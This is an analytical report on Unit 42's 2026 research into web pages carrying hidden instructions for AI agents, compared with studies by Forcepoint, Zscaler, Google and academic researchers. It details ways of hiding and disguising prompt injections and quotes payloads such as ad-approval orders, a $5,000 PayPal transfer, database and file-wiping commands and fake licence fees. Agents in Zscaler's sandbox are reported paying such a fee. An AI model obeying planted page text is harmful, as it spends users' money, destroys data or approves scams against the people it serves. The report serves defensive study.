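# Unit 42's research on web pages that carry hidden instructions for AI agents

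## How a web page can hide instructions for an AI system

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published on 3 March 2026, reports on live web pages containing text intended to instruct AI systems. Unit 42 is the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, a company that sells security products to businesses. Unit 42 researchers Beliz Kaleli, Shehroze Farooqi, Oleksii Starov and Nabeel Mohamed wrote the report. They took the pages from the company's telemetry, the data its products collect from the traffic and pages they inspect. The systems at risk are large language models ("models" from here on) and AI agents. Models read and produce text, and they power chatbots. In an AI agent, a model carries out tasks with tools such as a browser, an email account or a means of payment.

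Earlier research had mostly shown what such text could do under test conditions. The four researchers wanted to show that people were already using it on the open web, and to sort the pages by what the writer of the text wanted and how they had constructed it. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these pages, and the report lists the products. Telemetry of this kind can confirm that a page contains an instruction, but the writer's intent has to be inferred from the text, and finding out whether any model obeyed requires evidence from outside the page.

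### Orders and page text in one stream

Developers who build an application on a model normally give it instructions, for example to answer customers' questions about a shop. Prompt injection is text that tries to make the model depart from those instructions. In direct prompt injection, the user types that text. *What is prompt injection?*, on the security company Kaspersky's research site Securelist, gives the example of users who persuaded a car dealer's chatbot to sell them a vehicle for one dollar (the dealer did not honour the sale). In indirect prompt injection, which Unit 42 abbreviates to IDPI, someone places the instruction in content that a model will read while working for somebody else, such as a web page or a document. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described this early on in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), and wrote that people had until then assumed the user was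 the one prompting the model.

Both kinds work because an application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any fetched page into a single text, which the model continues one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that it never runs the contents. A model has no such separation. In David C's example, a recruiter's system tells a model to score a CV and then pastes in the CV, where the candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it for interview. Nothing in the model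 marks the recruiter's sentence as an instruction and the candidate's as material to assess. Developers can label page text as data, or train a model to give its developer's instructions priority over anything on a page. Both measures help, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix this flaw the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

Suppose a person asks an agent to compare garden sheds at three shops, and one shop's page contains a planted instruction. The shop itself could have put it there, or a customer who left a review, or a company that supplies an advertisement. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites a measurement that found third parties on 92% of web pages. The agent's software opens the page, converts it into a form the model can read, and adds it to the request. The model replies with a next step, such as clicking a particular button. If the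 model treats the planted instruction as part of its task, it replies with the step that the instruction's author wanted. The software then performs that step in the browser, where the user may already be logged in to a shop, a mailbox or a bank.

Hidden text cannot send a request or submit a form by itself. It relies on an agent that acts with the user's authority, so the possible harm grows with what the agent is allowed to do. Because the text contains no code, it also gets past the filters that websites use to remove hostile code from comments. Even a system without tools can produce a wrong verdict. For example, the scam advertisement in Unit 42's report contained instructions for an automated reviewer to approve it.

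### What people see and what the model receives

Systems give a model a web page in different forms, called page representations. Some pass on the source code, which is the HTML file from the server with all its tags, comments and scripts. Others strip the tags and pass on the extracted text. Others load the page in a browser and build a structured snapshot that lists headings, links, buttons and text fields with their labels, often from the "accessibility tree" that browsers maintain for screen readers. Some agents use a screenshot instead, or combine a screenshot with text. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public archive of web pages for injected instructions. They also tested the raw response, which includes headers that the server sends before the page and that browsers do not display.

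A hidden instruction must be somewhere that people do not see and that at least one of these representations preserves. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) put six instructions for AI assistants on a fake council page about bin collections. One was in an HTML comment (a note in the source code that browsers do not display), one was in the description attached to an image, and one was in a block that the page's styling stopped the browser from drawing. Another was in white text on a white background, another was in an element one pixel wide, and the last was in plain view. Software that extracted the page's text dropped the comment and the image description but kept the other four instructions, which looked the same as the rest of the text.

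This happens because an extractor collects the text in the file and ignores the styling rules, so it includes white text and blocks that the browser never draws. The comment and the image description were missing because neither counts as page text. A system that read the page's source code would have received them too.

An agent that works only from screenshots cannot read text that the browser does not draw on the screen. It also has to scroll to see the rest of a page, and *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that an agent working from page structure may take in a button below the visible part of the page before a screenshot-based agent reaches it. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden prompts in PDF files, describes a similar mismatch outside web pages, in which attackers alter a document's fonts so that the letters on the screen differ from the characters that software extracts.

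### Ways of placing the instruction

Unit 42 counts 22 techniques. In the text, it names ten delivery methods, which are ways to place the instruction in the page, and twelve wording methods, which are ways to phrase or encode it. Unit 42 calls the wording methods "jailbreak methods". Most of the examples come from the scam advertisement, a single page that uses many of the methods.

Five of the delivery methods conceal text visually:

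- Zero-sizing shrinks the letters to nothing, or puts them in a box of no height that cuts off whatever does not fit.
- Off-screen positioning gives the text coordinates thousands of pixels above or to the left of the visible page.
- Rendering suppression uses styling rules that tell the browser not to show an element.
- Transparency leaves the text in place and makes it fully see-through.
- Camouflage gives the text the colour of its background.

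All five methods rely on the difference Saxton measured between a browser that applies styling and a program that reads the page without it. Khodayari and colleagues found other variants in use, such as covering the text with another element.

Two more methods put the instruction in parts of a page's code that do not normally contain prose. An author can write a sentence into an HTML tag's attributes, which are small labelled values that scripts use and browsers mostly do not display. An author can also put the sentence inside the code of an embedded image, in a section that conventional software does not parse as markup. A security tool that looks for active code is unlikely to check either place, but a model that receives the source code also receives the sentence. These methods reach fewer models, however, because a plain text extractor would probably discard the attribute, judging by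 the image description on Saxton's page.

A script can add hidden text after a page has loaded, which evades scanners that inspect only the original file. The scam advertisement stored approval-style instructions in encoded form, and a script decoded them in the visitor's browser and inserted them as invisible, off-screen text. The page delayed this step so that a scanner that does run scripts might finish before the text appeared. It also drew text onto a canvas, an area that holds only pixels, though software that recognises letters in images can still read it. An AI system that downloads the file without running scripts won't get the decoded text either, so this method is suited to targeting agents that drive a real browser.

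An attacker can hide instructions in a web address without changing any page. In *HashJack*, a study by the security company Cato Networks, Simonovich (2025) put instructions after the "#" in links to legitimate websites. Browsers do not send that part of an address to the server, so neither the site's owner nor a company's network filters can see it. However, some AI assistants built into browsers passed the full address to their model. The attack worked on Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft's Copilot for Edge and Google's Gemini for Chrome, but not on Claude for Chrome or OpenAI's Atlas. Microsoft and Perplexity applied fixes. Google classed the behaviour as intended, and the issue was still open when Simonovich published in November 2025.

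This was a company's demonstration on made-up sites, not an observed attack, and it is the only example Unit 42 gives of the method. The methods named in the text total 22 only if this one is counted. That is hard to reconcile with the report's summary, which says attackers used all 22 in the wild.

The tenth delivery method is to write the instruction as ordinary visible text, typically in a footer, and count on people not reading that far. This is crude, but the instruction appears in every representation of the page, including screenshots.

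Khodayari and colleagues also found instructions in two places missing from Unit 42's list. One is server headers, some with names invented to address AI systems. The other is the machine-readable data that many sites publish for search engines. Automated visitors read both, but people do not.

### Ways of wording it

An instruction may have to pass a filter before it reaches the model. Simple filters look for fixed phrases, such as a demand to disregard earlier instructions. Nine of the twelve wording methods disguise the phrase to get it past the filter while keeping it understandable to the model. According to Unit 42, these methods exploit the fact that the filter matches strings exactly while the model tolerates noise.

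Five of the nine techniques alter or break up the characters. An author can insert invisible characters between the letters of a word, or replace a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks identical. Either way, the word looks normal to a person but is a different string to the filter. An author can also split the instruction across several page elements, so that each fragment is harmless on its own and the sentence comes together when software joins the text of the whole block. A fourth technique garbles the text with odd punctuation and broken phrasing. The fifth uses a control character meant for right-to-left scripts such as Arabic and Hebrew to reverse the order in which the letters appear on the screen, while the stored text keeps its meaning.

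The other four are encodings, which write the same characters in another notation. Web pages have a numeric code for every character, and web addresses have their own code. Base64, a standard way of representing any data as plain letters and digits, turns a sentence into what looks like a random string. Nested encoding applies one code on top of another, so a filter has to decode the text more than once before it finds anything to match. If no other software decodes the text before it reaches the model, the model has to do so itself, and heavier disguise presumably stops some models, as well as some filters, from recognizing the instructions.

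The remaining methods work on meaning. The author can repeat the instruction in several languages, in case a filter recognizes only the English version. The advertisement used French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew, among others. The author can also insert a fake data structure that imitates the format programs use to exchange records. The text includes the brackets that would close the current record, followed by a new entry that marks the item as having passed validation. This resembles SQL injection, and it works because the model receives the real record and the forged one as the same kind of text.

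The third method, social engineering, tries to persuade the model without disguising the wording of the instructions. The text poses as a security update, a compliance test or a message from an administrator, or tells the model that it is now in a "developer mode" without its usual limits. This exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions that look official. Unit 42 found that the pages in its telemetry relied mainly on this method, so the elaborate encodings of the scam advertisement are not typical. Filters are a weak defense against it. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

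Unit 42 could not say which of the 22 methods succeed. It had little visibility into successful attacks, so it graded the severity of each page by what the page's author appeared to want.

### What people had found before

Unit 42 describes the real-world cases before its own as largely low-impact or anecdotal. One of the first was in March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information (Lin, 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*).

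In 2024, Kaspersky researchers looked for such pages by searching three search engines and the company's own collections of scam pages and emails for stock phrases that tell a model to disregard earlier instructions. They found just under a thousand pages containing the wording and sorted those they judged to be real injections into four uses. Job seekers asked screening software to praise them, and product pages included requests for chatbots to recommend the product. Opponents of AI posted protests on their own sites, and social media users directed the phrases at accounts they took for bots.

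The protests include the anti-scraping notes that Unit 42 mentions. One Brazilian artist's site forbade AI systems to use its content and demanded that any response contain a random word after every real one. Protesters mostly left such notes in plain view, and Securelist assumes they were writing for human visitors. Securelist even took a command to delete a computer's entire file system as a joke, reasoning that nobody would give a model both internet access and full control of a machine. This reading of the author's intent rests partly on an assumption about the AI systems of 2024.

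Kaspersky's *Indirect prompt injection* (2024), which announced the survey on 13 August, reported no malicious use for financial gain. Vladislav Tushkanov, a research manager at the company, still called the technique a novel vulnerability that needs robust security measures. The survey left out images and disguised text because they are hard to detect, so this finding applies only to plainly worded instructions.

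The largest counts since then have come from résumés. ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm, told reporters that it finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). *ResumeShield* (2026) cites a study of some 200,000 résumés that found hidden injections in about 1%. The two figures come from different pools of applicants, and such counts include hidden text other than instructions to a model. Of the six real cases that *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reproduces, at least four hide claims about the candidate, such as a list of skills or a certificate. Securelist mentions anecdotes of applicants who added the name of a prestigious school in invisible type before language models were common.

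Some researchers have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. After the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported the practice in July 2025, Lin searched the preprint server arXiv and found 18 manuscripts with such instructions in white or microscopic type. Most called for a positive review or a recommendation to accept. Three supplied an outline for the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. One author planned to withdraw a manuscript, while another defended the text as a trap for reviewers who hand their work to a model. Lin rejects that defence because a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, and these instructions all helped the author. Organisers of the 40th Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, a machine-learning conference, later set a trap closer to Lin's description by hiding prompts in the papers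 under review that tell a model to use telltale phrases. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* quotes objections that this erodes trust.

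## The pages Unit 42 found and what they asked for

### The scam advertisement

The most elaborate page in Unit 42's report is an advertisement for "military glasses", which the team first described in a LinkedIn post in December 2025. Visitors see a picture of sunglasses, a fake special discount and fake comments. Clicking on the discount brings up a "Buy Now" button that leads to a shop on another domain, so ordinary shoppers stand to lose money. The hidden text is meant for AI systems that check advertisements before anyone sees them.

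In that text, the scammer tells the checker that its old instructions have ended and new ones apply, claims that a compliance team has already validated the advertisement, and repeats the word "APPROVED" several times. If the checker obeyed, the scam would reach more people.

Unit 42 counted 24 attempts to deliver this one message. The page's author had labelled them in the code, with notes such as "Layer 1: font-size 0 basic injection". Repetition makes sense because the scammer cannot see the system they are trying to fool. Every representation of the page leaves out some of the hidden copies, and a filter that catches one version may miss another. Only one copy has to reach the model, and visitors see none of them, so adding more takes little effort. Extra copies also increase the risk of detection, because a security scanner can flag the page after recognising just one. The labels are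 harder to explain, since they reveal the trick to anyone who opens the source code. They may come from a template or a collection of known techniques, but that is a guess.

Unit 42 headed its account "The First Real-World AI Ad Review Bypass with IDPI", but the researchers write that they know of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad checker in actual use. They do not name a network that ran the advertisement or a checker that read it. AI Productivity's *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web* nevertheless describes the page as the first documented success against a commercial moderation system, and describes the 24 attempts as 24 separate techniques. Evidence of a bypass would have to come from an advertising network's review records. Even an approval would not show that the hidden instructions worked, because checkers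 presumably also approve scams that contain no hidden text. Testing their effect would require submitting the same page with and without the instructions and comparing the verdicts.

### The severity scale

Unit 42 grades each page on a four-level scale, based on the harm that would result if a model obeyed its hidden instructions. The scam advertisement is at the second-highest level.

| Level | Harm if a model obeyed | Numbered cases at this level |
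|---|---|---|
| Low | Wasted effort or useless output, with no lasting damage | Irrelevant output; a word repeated millions of times |
| Medium | A biased judgement outside financial matters | A job candidate; a spa |
| High | Financial loss, or a scam that gets past a gatekeeper | A fake betting site; a paid plan; a donation; running shoes; a $5,000 transfer |
| Critical | Lost data, crashed systems or leaked confidential information | A database deletion order; a file-wiping command with a fork bomb; a request for company contacts |

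Unit 42 also includes intent in its severity definitions, describing it as "playful, protective or non-malicious" for low-severity pages and destructive for critical ones. But it infers both intent and harm from the same few words on a page. A page that says "delete your database" gets the highest severity rating even if the writer was joking, because an agent that had database access and followed the instruction would do the same damage either way.

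Unit 42's scale can assign almost any severity level to a site owner who simply wants to keep AI systems away. Ordinary anti-scraping text is rated low, text that triggers an assistant's safety filters so that it refuses the page is medium, and a file-wiping command aimed at scrapers is critical. The rating also doesn't account for how likely the harm is. For example, an instruction to delete a database does nothing to a scraper that only stores text. The scale is therefore more useful for a company deciding what its own agent must never be able to do than for judging how dangerous a page's author is.

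### The twelve cases

In the search manipulation case, a site poses as the Indian home of the betting brand 1win. The operator states in the visible footer that it is the official site and recommends it as the only trusted source. Unit 42 calls this SEO poisoning, after search engine optimisation, the practice of getting pages to rank highly in search results. If a chatbot repeated the claim, a person looking for the real betting site would end up on a phishing page. The impersonation would be harmful even if no model read the footer, so there is little doubt about the operator's intent.

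Four cases involve payments, and some look much more like fraud than others. The running shoe page offers a "Speedster Prototype" for $45, supposedly half price, with checkout by credit card or cryptocurrency. In text positioned off the screen, the author announces a critical system override, says card payment is preferred, and warns the agent to buy immediately or fail a test. The mention of a test could mean a researcher built the page as an experiment, or it could be a pretext, as in other social engineering Unit 42 observed.

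On two other websites, someone hid instructions to open a PayPal link, send $5,000 and confirm the purchase. Unit 42 treats this as attempted theft. It could instead be a joke, because the writer asked for a large round sum with hardly any pretext, and the PayPal account has the same name as one of the two sites.

The remaining two payment cases are closer to aggressive selling. One is in a script on the landing page of what appears to be a service selling access to language models. The description of a "Pro" plan lists its request limits and features, along with an instruction directing the agent to a subscription page and a Google login. Unit 42 interprets this as an attempt to sign the victim up without consent. A seller writing for AI customers might produce much the same text, but a user whose agent subscribed without asking would still have a subscription they hadn't agreed to. The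 other case is in the metadata of a site that offers 3D models, which directs AI systems to a donation page run by the payment company Stripe. Asking for donations is normal, but an agent might pay without checking with its user.

The first of the two destruction cases is a single hidden line with an instruction to delete a database. The second page contains a demand that AI systems stop scraping, along with a Linux command that erases the whole file system and a fork bomb, which is short code that keeps starting copies of itself until the computer runs out of resources. Unit 42 describes this page as an attempt to block AI analysis and data extraction, which suggests that the site owner wants to punish scrapers. Securelist took a similar command as a joke in 2024, but such a command could now do real damage because coding agents routinely have both internet access and control of a machine.

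The data theft case is a visible copyright notice in the footer of a personal website. The notice forbids reuse without written permission, then asks readers that work for a company to provide the company's contact details. Judging from the rest of the notice, the author may have wanted to find out who was copying the site. Unit 42 rates the request as critical, above both the scam advertisement and the fake betting site.

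Two pages carry hidden text meant to bias an AI's judgement. The first is a personal website, where transparent off-screen text instructs screening software to rate the candidate "Extremely qualified" and other AI agents to stay out. Unit 42 labels this page both recruitment manipulation and benign anti-scraping. The second is the website of a spa in Costa Rica, where tiny text in the background colour asks for a positive review that includes advantages over competitors and no criticism. The medium level is meant for "non-financial contexts", which is an odd fit for a business trying to win customers.

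The last two cases are nuisances. One page has invisible text that imitates the start of an administrator's session, followed by an instruction to produce irrelevant output. Unit 42's example of such output is a flan recipe. The other page is a blog post with a hidden instruction to write the word "cabbage" five million times.

### Attackers, protesters and pranksters

Unit 42's summary attributes the attacks to "malicious websites". That fits the scam advertisement and the betting site, but there is direct evidence of another motive for the cabbage line. The same sentence appears in Bailey and Bell's *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, which suggests ending every blog post with it. The reason given in Bailey's original essay is that OpenAI had collected Bailey's writing without permission. Bailey doubted that robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors should leave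 alone, would help, because scrapers can ignore it.

Other people then copied the idea. In Go Make Things' *poisoning the ai well*, a second developer describes adding hidden text to every page of a site. The developer also hid it from screen readers so that it would not bother blind visitors. The text was meant to give a model a slow, expensive task and ideally crash it. These developers are openly and deliberately interfering with other people's systems, but their target is companies that take their text. An agent summarizing a page for a reader would receive the same instruction.

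No comparable statement exists for the other personal pages. In context, the anti-scraping command, the copyright notice and the candidate's "stay out" order can reasonably be read as protest, but the database line is too short to interpret with confidence. Unit 42 has no category for instructions whose purpose is unclear. Khodayari and colleagues divided the instructions they found into offensive and defensive ones, with a separate class for those whose purpose they could not determine from the text. But they classed demands for endless nonsense as offensive, and would probably have classed the cabbage line the same way. Their defensive group includes honeypots, which tell an AI visitor to do something that reveals it as a bot to the site's owner, such as contacting a particular address. A scanner with no information about who wrote a honeypot could easily mistake it for an attempt to hijack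 an agent.

These labels have practical effects. Unit 42 ends its report with "indicators of compromise", a list of addresses for security teams to watch for or block. The list includes bloggers' sites alongside the scam shop and the fake betting site. Palo Alto Networks shared the findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members use such information to update their own products, so security software could block a blog because of its author's protest. Unit 42's own article opens with a visible note telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes, which shows that an instruction to a model is not enough to make a page malicious.

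### Forcepoint's ten pages

In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint published a similar collection, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Sewani found the pages through telemetry that flagged phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions" and "If you are an LLM". One of the ten is on a site Unit 42 had already listed, the one with the $5,000 PayPal order, so the two collections are not fully independent. Another, which has a Stripe link in its metadata, closely resembles the donation case but is on a different site. Neither company establishes whether the same person wrote both pages.

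Unit 42 and Sewani disagree about where the order is on the page they both discuss. Unit 42 classifies it as text hidden by styling rules, while Sewani locates it in an HTML comment, and Unit 42's own screenshot also shows a comment. Text extractors like the one in Saxton's test drop comments but keep text hidden by styling, so if Sewani is right, fewer AI systems would have received the order than Unit 42's classification implies. Sewani also takes the exact sum and step-by-step directions as a sign of a weapon "intended for immediate execution". But exact directions are easy to write and would suit the joke just as well.

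Several of Sewani's other pages have innocent explanations that the report does not consider:

- One page asks AI assistants for a secret API key (a password for software) and tells them not to reveal "the flag". In hacking contests, the flag is the hidden string that players have to find, so this may be a puzzle whose author did not want models to solve it.
- Another claims that the copyright owner has forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page, and asks for a poem about corn instead. Sewani calls it a denial-of-service attack, but it reads like an anti-scraping note.
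- A third sends agents to an administration page under the pretext of a security assessment. An attacker might want that, and so might an owner who uses the address as a honeypot.
- A page that tries to make models refuse to respond carries the developer's label "AI funnies". Sewani suspects that the label is a cover story. It may just be accurate.

The evidence of an attempt to destroy data is stronger on a page with a visible command to delete what Sewani takes to be a backup folder, but the command would do nothing on a computer without a folder of that name.

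Sewani argues that similar wording on several domains points to "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". A simpler explanation for at least some of it is that people copy lines like the cabbage one from each other's blogs. A single owner can also repeat the same wording. One of Sewani's pages has an instruction for models to send users to the site itself and then "Stop here", and Khodayari and colleagues found a similar instruction on 359 pages, all on one host. Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but the article documents no payment, deletion or leak. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Forcepoint's findings with a Google study from the same week, which also found pranks. It notes that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

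### Zscaler's two campaigns

Three months later, another security company, Zscaler, described something closer to a campaign in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The first of its two scams starts with a made-up library for the programming language Python. The scammer wrote a documentation page for the library and filled the page's code with search terms so that it would rank highly in searches for installation help. A coding agent that followed the search result would read that a missing licence had caused an error and that a $3 developer key would fix it. The scammer put this claim in the machine-readable data meant for search engines and repeated it in off-screen text. The agent could pay by card through Stripe or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed wallet. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page displays a fake key. Human developers see the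 same payment options, so the page can cheat them too.

This is a much more plausible way to steal from an agent than the PayPal order. The scammer presents the payment as a routine step in the job the user assigned, so the agent does not have to abandon its task. A $3 charge is also more likely than a $5,000 one to fall within the user's spending limit for the agent. An instruction worded like software documentation need not contain any of the phrases Sewani's telemetry looked for.

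Zscaler traced the page to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar website. According to SC Media, the other sites asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses, among other things. One of the ten is the running shoe page from Unit 42's report. This makes it less likely that the shoe page was an isolated experiment, and more likely that the "test" in its hidden text was a pretext. The sites could still be a larger experiment, because a researcher might build ten of them to compare lures. Zscaler treats the operator as a criminal but does not identify anyone.

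The second campaign resembles the betting case but is more elaborate. The scammer registered the name of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments, under the ending ".auction". Hidden text near the bottom of the page tells models to ignore their previous directions, treat the site as the authoritative one, and rank it first for searches such as "Is DeBank safe?". It also tells them not to mention the word "Auction", the part of the address most likely to make a user suspicious. In the page's machine-readable data, the scammer lists DeBank's real domain as the publisher.

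Zscaler did not report any victims. The wallet in the first campaign had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asks for, and Zscaler suspects it came from earlier scams. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) makes clear that the agents that paid were Zscaler's own, running in a sandbox with no real funds. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) nevertheless attributes financial losses to the campaigns. A secondary account of the advertisement similarly reported an attempt as a success.

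### Tools for sale

Criminals have also begun to sell software for writing such pages. *Notes from Underground*, a 2026 report by the security company Proofpoint, describes offers on closed forums that start at about $150 a month. They include generators for web pages, emails, PDF files and calendar invitations with hidden instructions. One sample is an advertisement whose image description contains an instruction to steal passwords from local files. The sellers' intent is much easier to judge than that of someone who puts a strange line in a website footer. It is less clear how well the products work. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process the instruction in one of the sample PDFs, because of where it is in the file. The report's only concrete example from the open web is Unit 42's scam advertisement. Proofpoint speculates that most criminals have little reason to switch to attacking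 AI systems while deceiving people still works so well.

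## How common such pages are

After its twelve cases, Unit 42 gives percentages for what the team detected in its telemetry. The three largest shares in each group are as follows:

| Group | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Irrelevant output, 28.6% | Data destruction, 14.2% | Bypassing AI content moderation, 9.5% |
| Delivery method | Visible text, 37.8% | HTML attributes, 19.8% | Rendering suppression, 16.9% |
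| Wording method | Social engineering, 85.2% | Fake data structure, 7.0% | Several languages, 2.1% |
| Domain ending | .com, 73.2% | .dev, 4.3% | .org, 4.0% |

In addition, 75.8% of the pages contained only one injected instruction.

These figures don't show how common such pages are, because the report gives neither the number of pages Unit 42 inspected nor the number that contained an instruction. It also gives no sampling method or error rate. The three intent shares match 6, 3 and 2 cases out of 21 to within a tenth of a percentage point, but they could equally come from thousands of cases.

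It is also unclear whether Unit 42 counted pages or instructions. Moderation bypass has a 9.5% share, but the report describes only one such page, a scam advertisement containing 24 attempts. Unit 42 may have counted each attempt separately, or it may have found other such pages and left them out of the report. The twelve cases described are not a representative sample. Four of them involve payments, but unauthorised transactions are not among the top three intents, so their share is at most 9.5%.

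The 85.2% figure for social engineering probably has more to do with how rarely authors disguise their wording than with how often they try to persuade. Unit 42 gave this label to all twelve cases, including the cabbage line, which has no pretext and claims no authority.

### A rate per million pages

Khodayari and colleagues published a count in April 2026 that does include the total number of pages searched. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion URLs (addresses of individual pages) on 24.8 million hosts (named sites, such as www.example.com).

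The researchers collected typical phrases from earlier studies, blog posts and industry reports, then swapped in other verbs and nouns until they had 3,963 phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches by whether each text worked as an instruction to a model or only quoted or described one. They judged similar matches in groups and the rest individually, and confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

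That is about 8 pages per million URLs, or one in 124,000. For hosts it is about 11 per million, or one in 87,000.

The host rate is usually the better guide to how many people write such instructions, because a site owner can put the same line on every page. Two hosts account for 1,463 pages with an instruction for a model to tell a story. Without them, the page rate would fall by roughly 15%, while the host rate would barely change. The page count is more informative for job boards and marketplaces, where many people write on the same host.

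Site operators wrote 80.6% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample. Another 17.6% were in material that a platform hosts for others, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. It therefore seems rare for strangers to plant instructions on someone else's site, at least in an archive that leaves out most social media.

An agent's chance of meeting such a page also depends on which sites it visits. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains and the highest rates between ranks 100,000 and 1 million. An agent that mostly visits well-known sites should therefore see fewer hidden instructions than the average suggests. Even if the average is low, a developer's agent searching for an obscure software library could land on a page like the fake documentation Zscaler found.

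### Copied lines and what they are for

Khodayari and colleagues also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. This brought the full set to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The two search engines returned only pages that matched the phrases, so the additions don't show how common pages with hidden instructions are.

Most of the instructions are copies. The researchers grouped sentences that differ only in a few words or numbers and found that 54 templates make up 95% of the set. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another, an instruction to return a fixed string indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, and almost exactly as many hosts send a server header called "X-LLM". Half of the hosts in the full set may therefore carry the same line because somebody copied it or because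 one piece of software adds it.

More than half of the instructions (8,469) are requests for garbage output, such as random numbers or endless repetition. Another 1,521 are meant to improve a reputation, for example by getting the agent to promote a product or cite a particular source as authoritative. More dangerous requests are rare. There are 157 command injections, such as orders to delete files or database tables, and 13 requests for data, such as secret keys or the developer's instructions to the model.

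Defensive uses are much more common than either. The researchers labelled 4,093 instructions as data protection, split about evenly between personal information and copyright. Another 3,096, including 598 honeypots on 18 hosts, are meant to expose bots. For instance, one job advertisement tells AI assistants to begin the application with "I AM A BOT".

These categories overlap because the reviewers could give one instruction several labels. Disruption appears on 1,864 hosts and data protection on 1,795, so at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts have both. One line in the set contains a request for random numbers, followed by a declaration that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their intellectual property to the public domain. The request counts as an attack under the researchers' scheme and the declaration as a defence, but together they read as one protest. Much of the garbage labelled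 "offensive" was probably also written in protest.

Google found a similar mix in *AI threats in the wild*, published the same month. Its researchers also searched Common Crawl for stock phrases. They had Google's model Gemini classify the intent of each match and judge whether the text belonged to the page's narrative or looked out of place. People then reviewed the results. Most of what remained was pranks, search promotion, attempts to deter AI agents, and harmless guidance on how to summarise a page. One prank was an instruction for assistants to change their tone. To deter agents, one site directed them to a page that streams endless text.

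Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and the one it shows was a site owner's experiment. It also found commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, which it considered unlikely to work. It did not see significant use of the advanced techniques that security researchers published in 2025. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* reports the same gap between published techniques and actual use among job applicants. Every injection in its data was a readable sentence, not a string of characters that an algorithm had tuned until a model obeyed it. About 60% of the injections combined several simple techniques.

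Unit 42's figure for data destruction is 14.2%, while only 1% of the instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' set are command injections. Different definitions explain some of the gap. Unit 42 counts a bare order to delete a database, while Khodayari and colleagues put orders for a model to alter or delete itself in a separate category, which contains another 263 instructions. Their set also includes thousands of copied requests for garbage output, which lower the 1% figure. The rest of the gap may come from differences between the pages that Palo Alto Networks inspects and those in a general archive, but Unit 42 publishes too little to check this.

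### Whether the number is growing

Among these groups, only Google has measured a trend. It repeated its scan on several editions of the archive and found a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Monthly editions also vary between 2 and 3 billion pages, and Google does not mention adjusting for their size. The malicious category also includes experiments and pranks, so the rise is weak evidence for Help Net Security's description of a web that is "slowly but surely filling up" with traps.

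Google expects more attacks, and more sophisticated ones, partly because AI systems have become more valuable targets and attackers can now use agents to automate their work. That is plausible, but it is a prediction based on incentives and does not depend on the 32% figure.

To see how long instructions stay online, Khodayari and colleagues checked the Internet Archive for older copies of the pages they had found in October 2025. It had copies of about nine pages in ten. The instruction was already there in 93% of the copies from three months earlier, 77% from six months earlier and 66% from a year earlier. The researchers call the instructions highly durable.

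That method favours durable pages and cannot show growth, because it starts from instructions that were still present in October 2025 and misses any that site owners had already removed. But when the researchers loaded the live pages in January 2026, 34% of the instructions placed in ordinary page elements had disappeared, for reasons such as expired listings and changed forms.

### Visible text, hidden text and server headers

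Unit 42 and Khodayari and colleagues seem to contradict each other on how people deliver instructions. Visible text is the most common method in Unit 42's telemetry, at 37.8%. Khodayari and colleagues classed about 87% of their instructions as not visible and found only 236 that a visitor could see. (Most of the remainder had gone by the time they checked.)

About half of the instructions in their set (7,887) were in server headers, which Unit 42 does not list as a delivery method. But this explains little of the gap, because even without the headers, only 236 of 7,500 instructions (3%) are visible.

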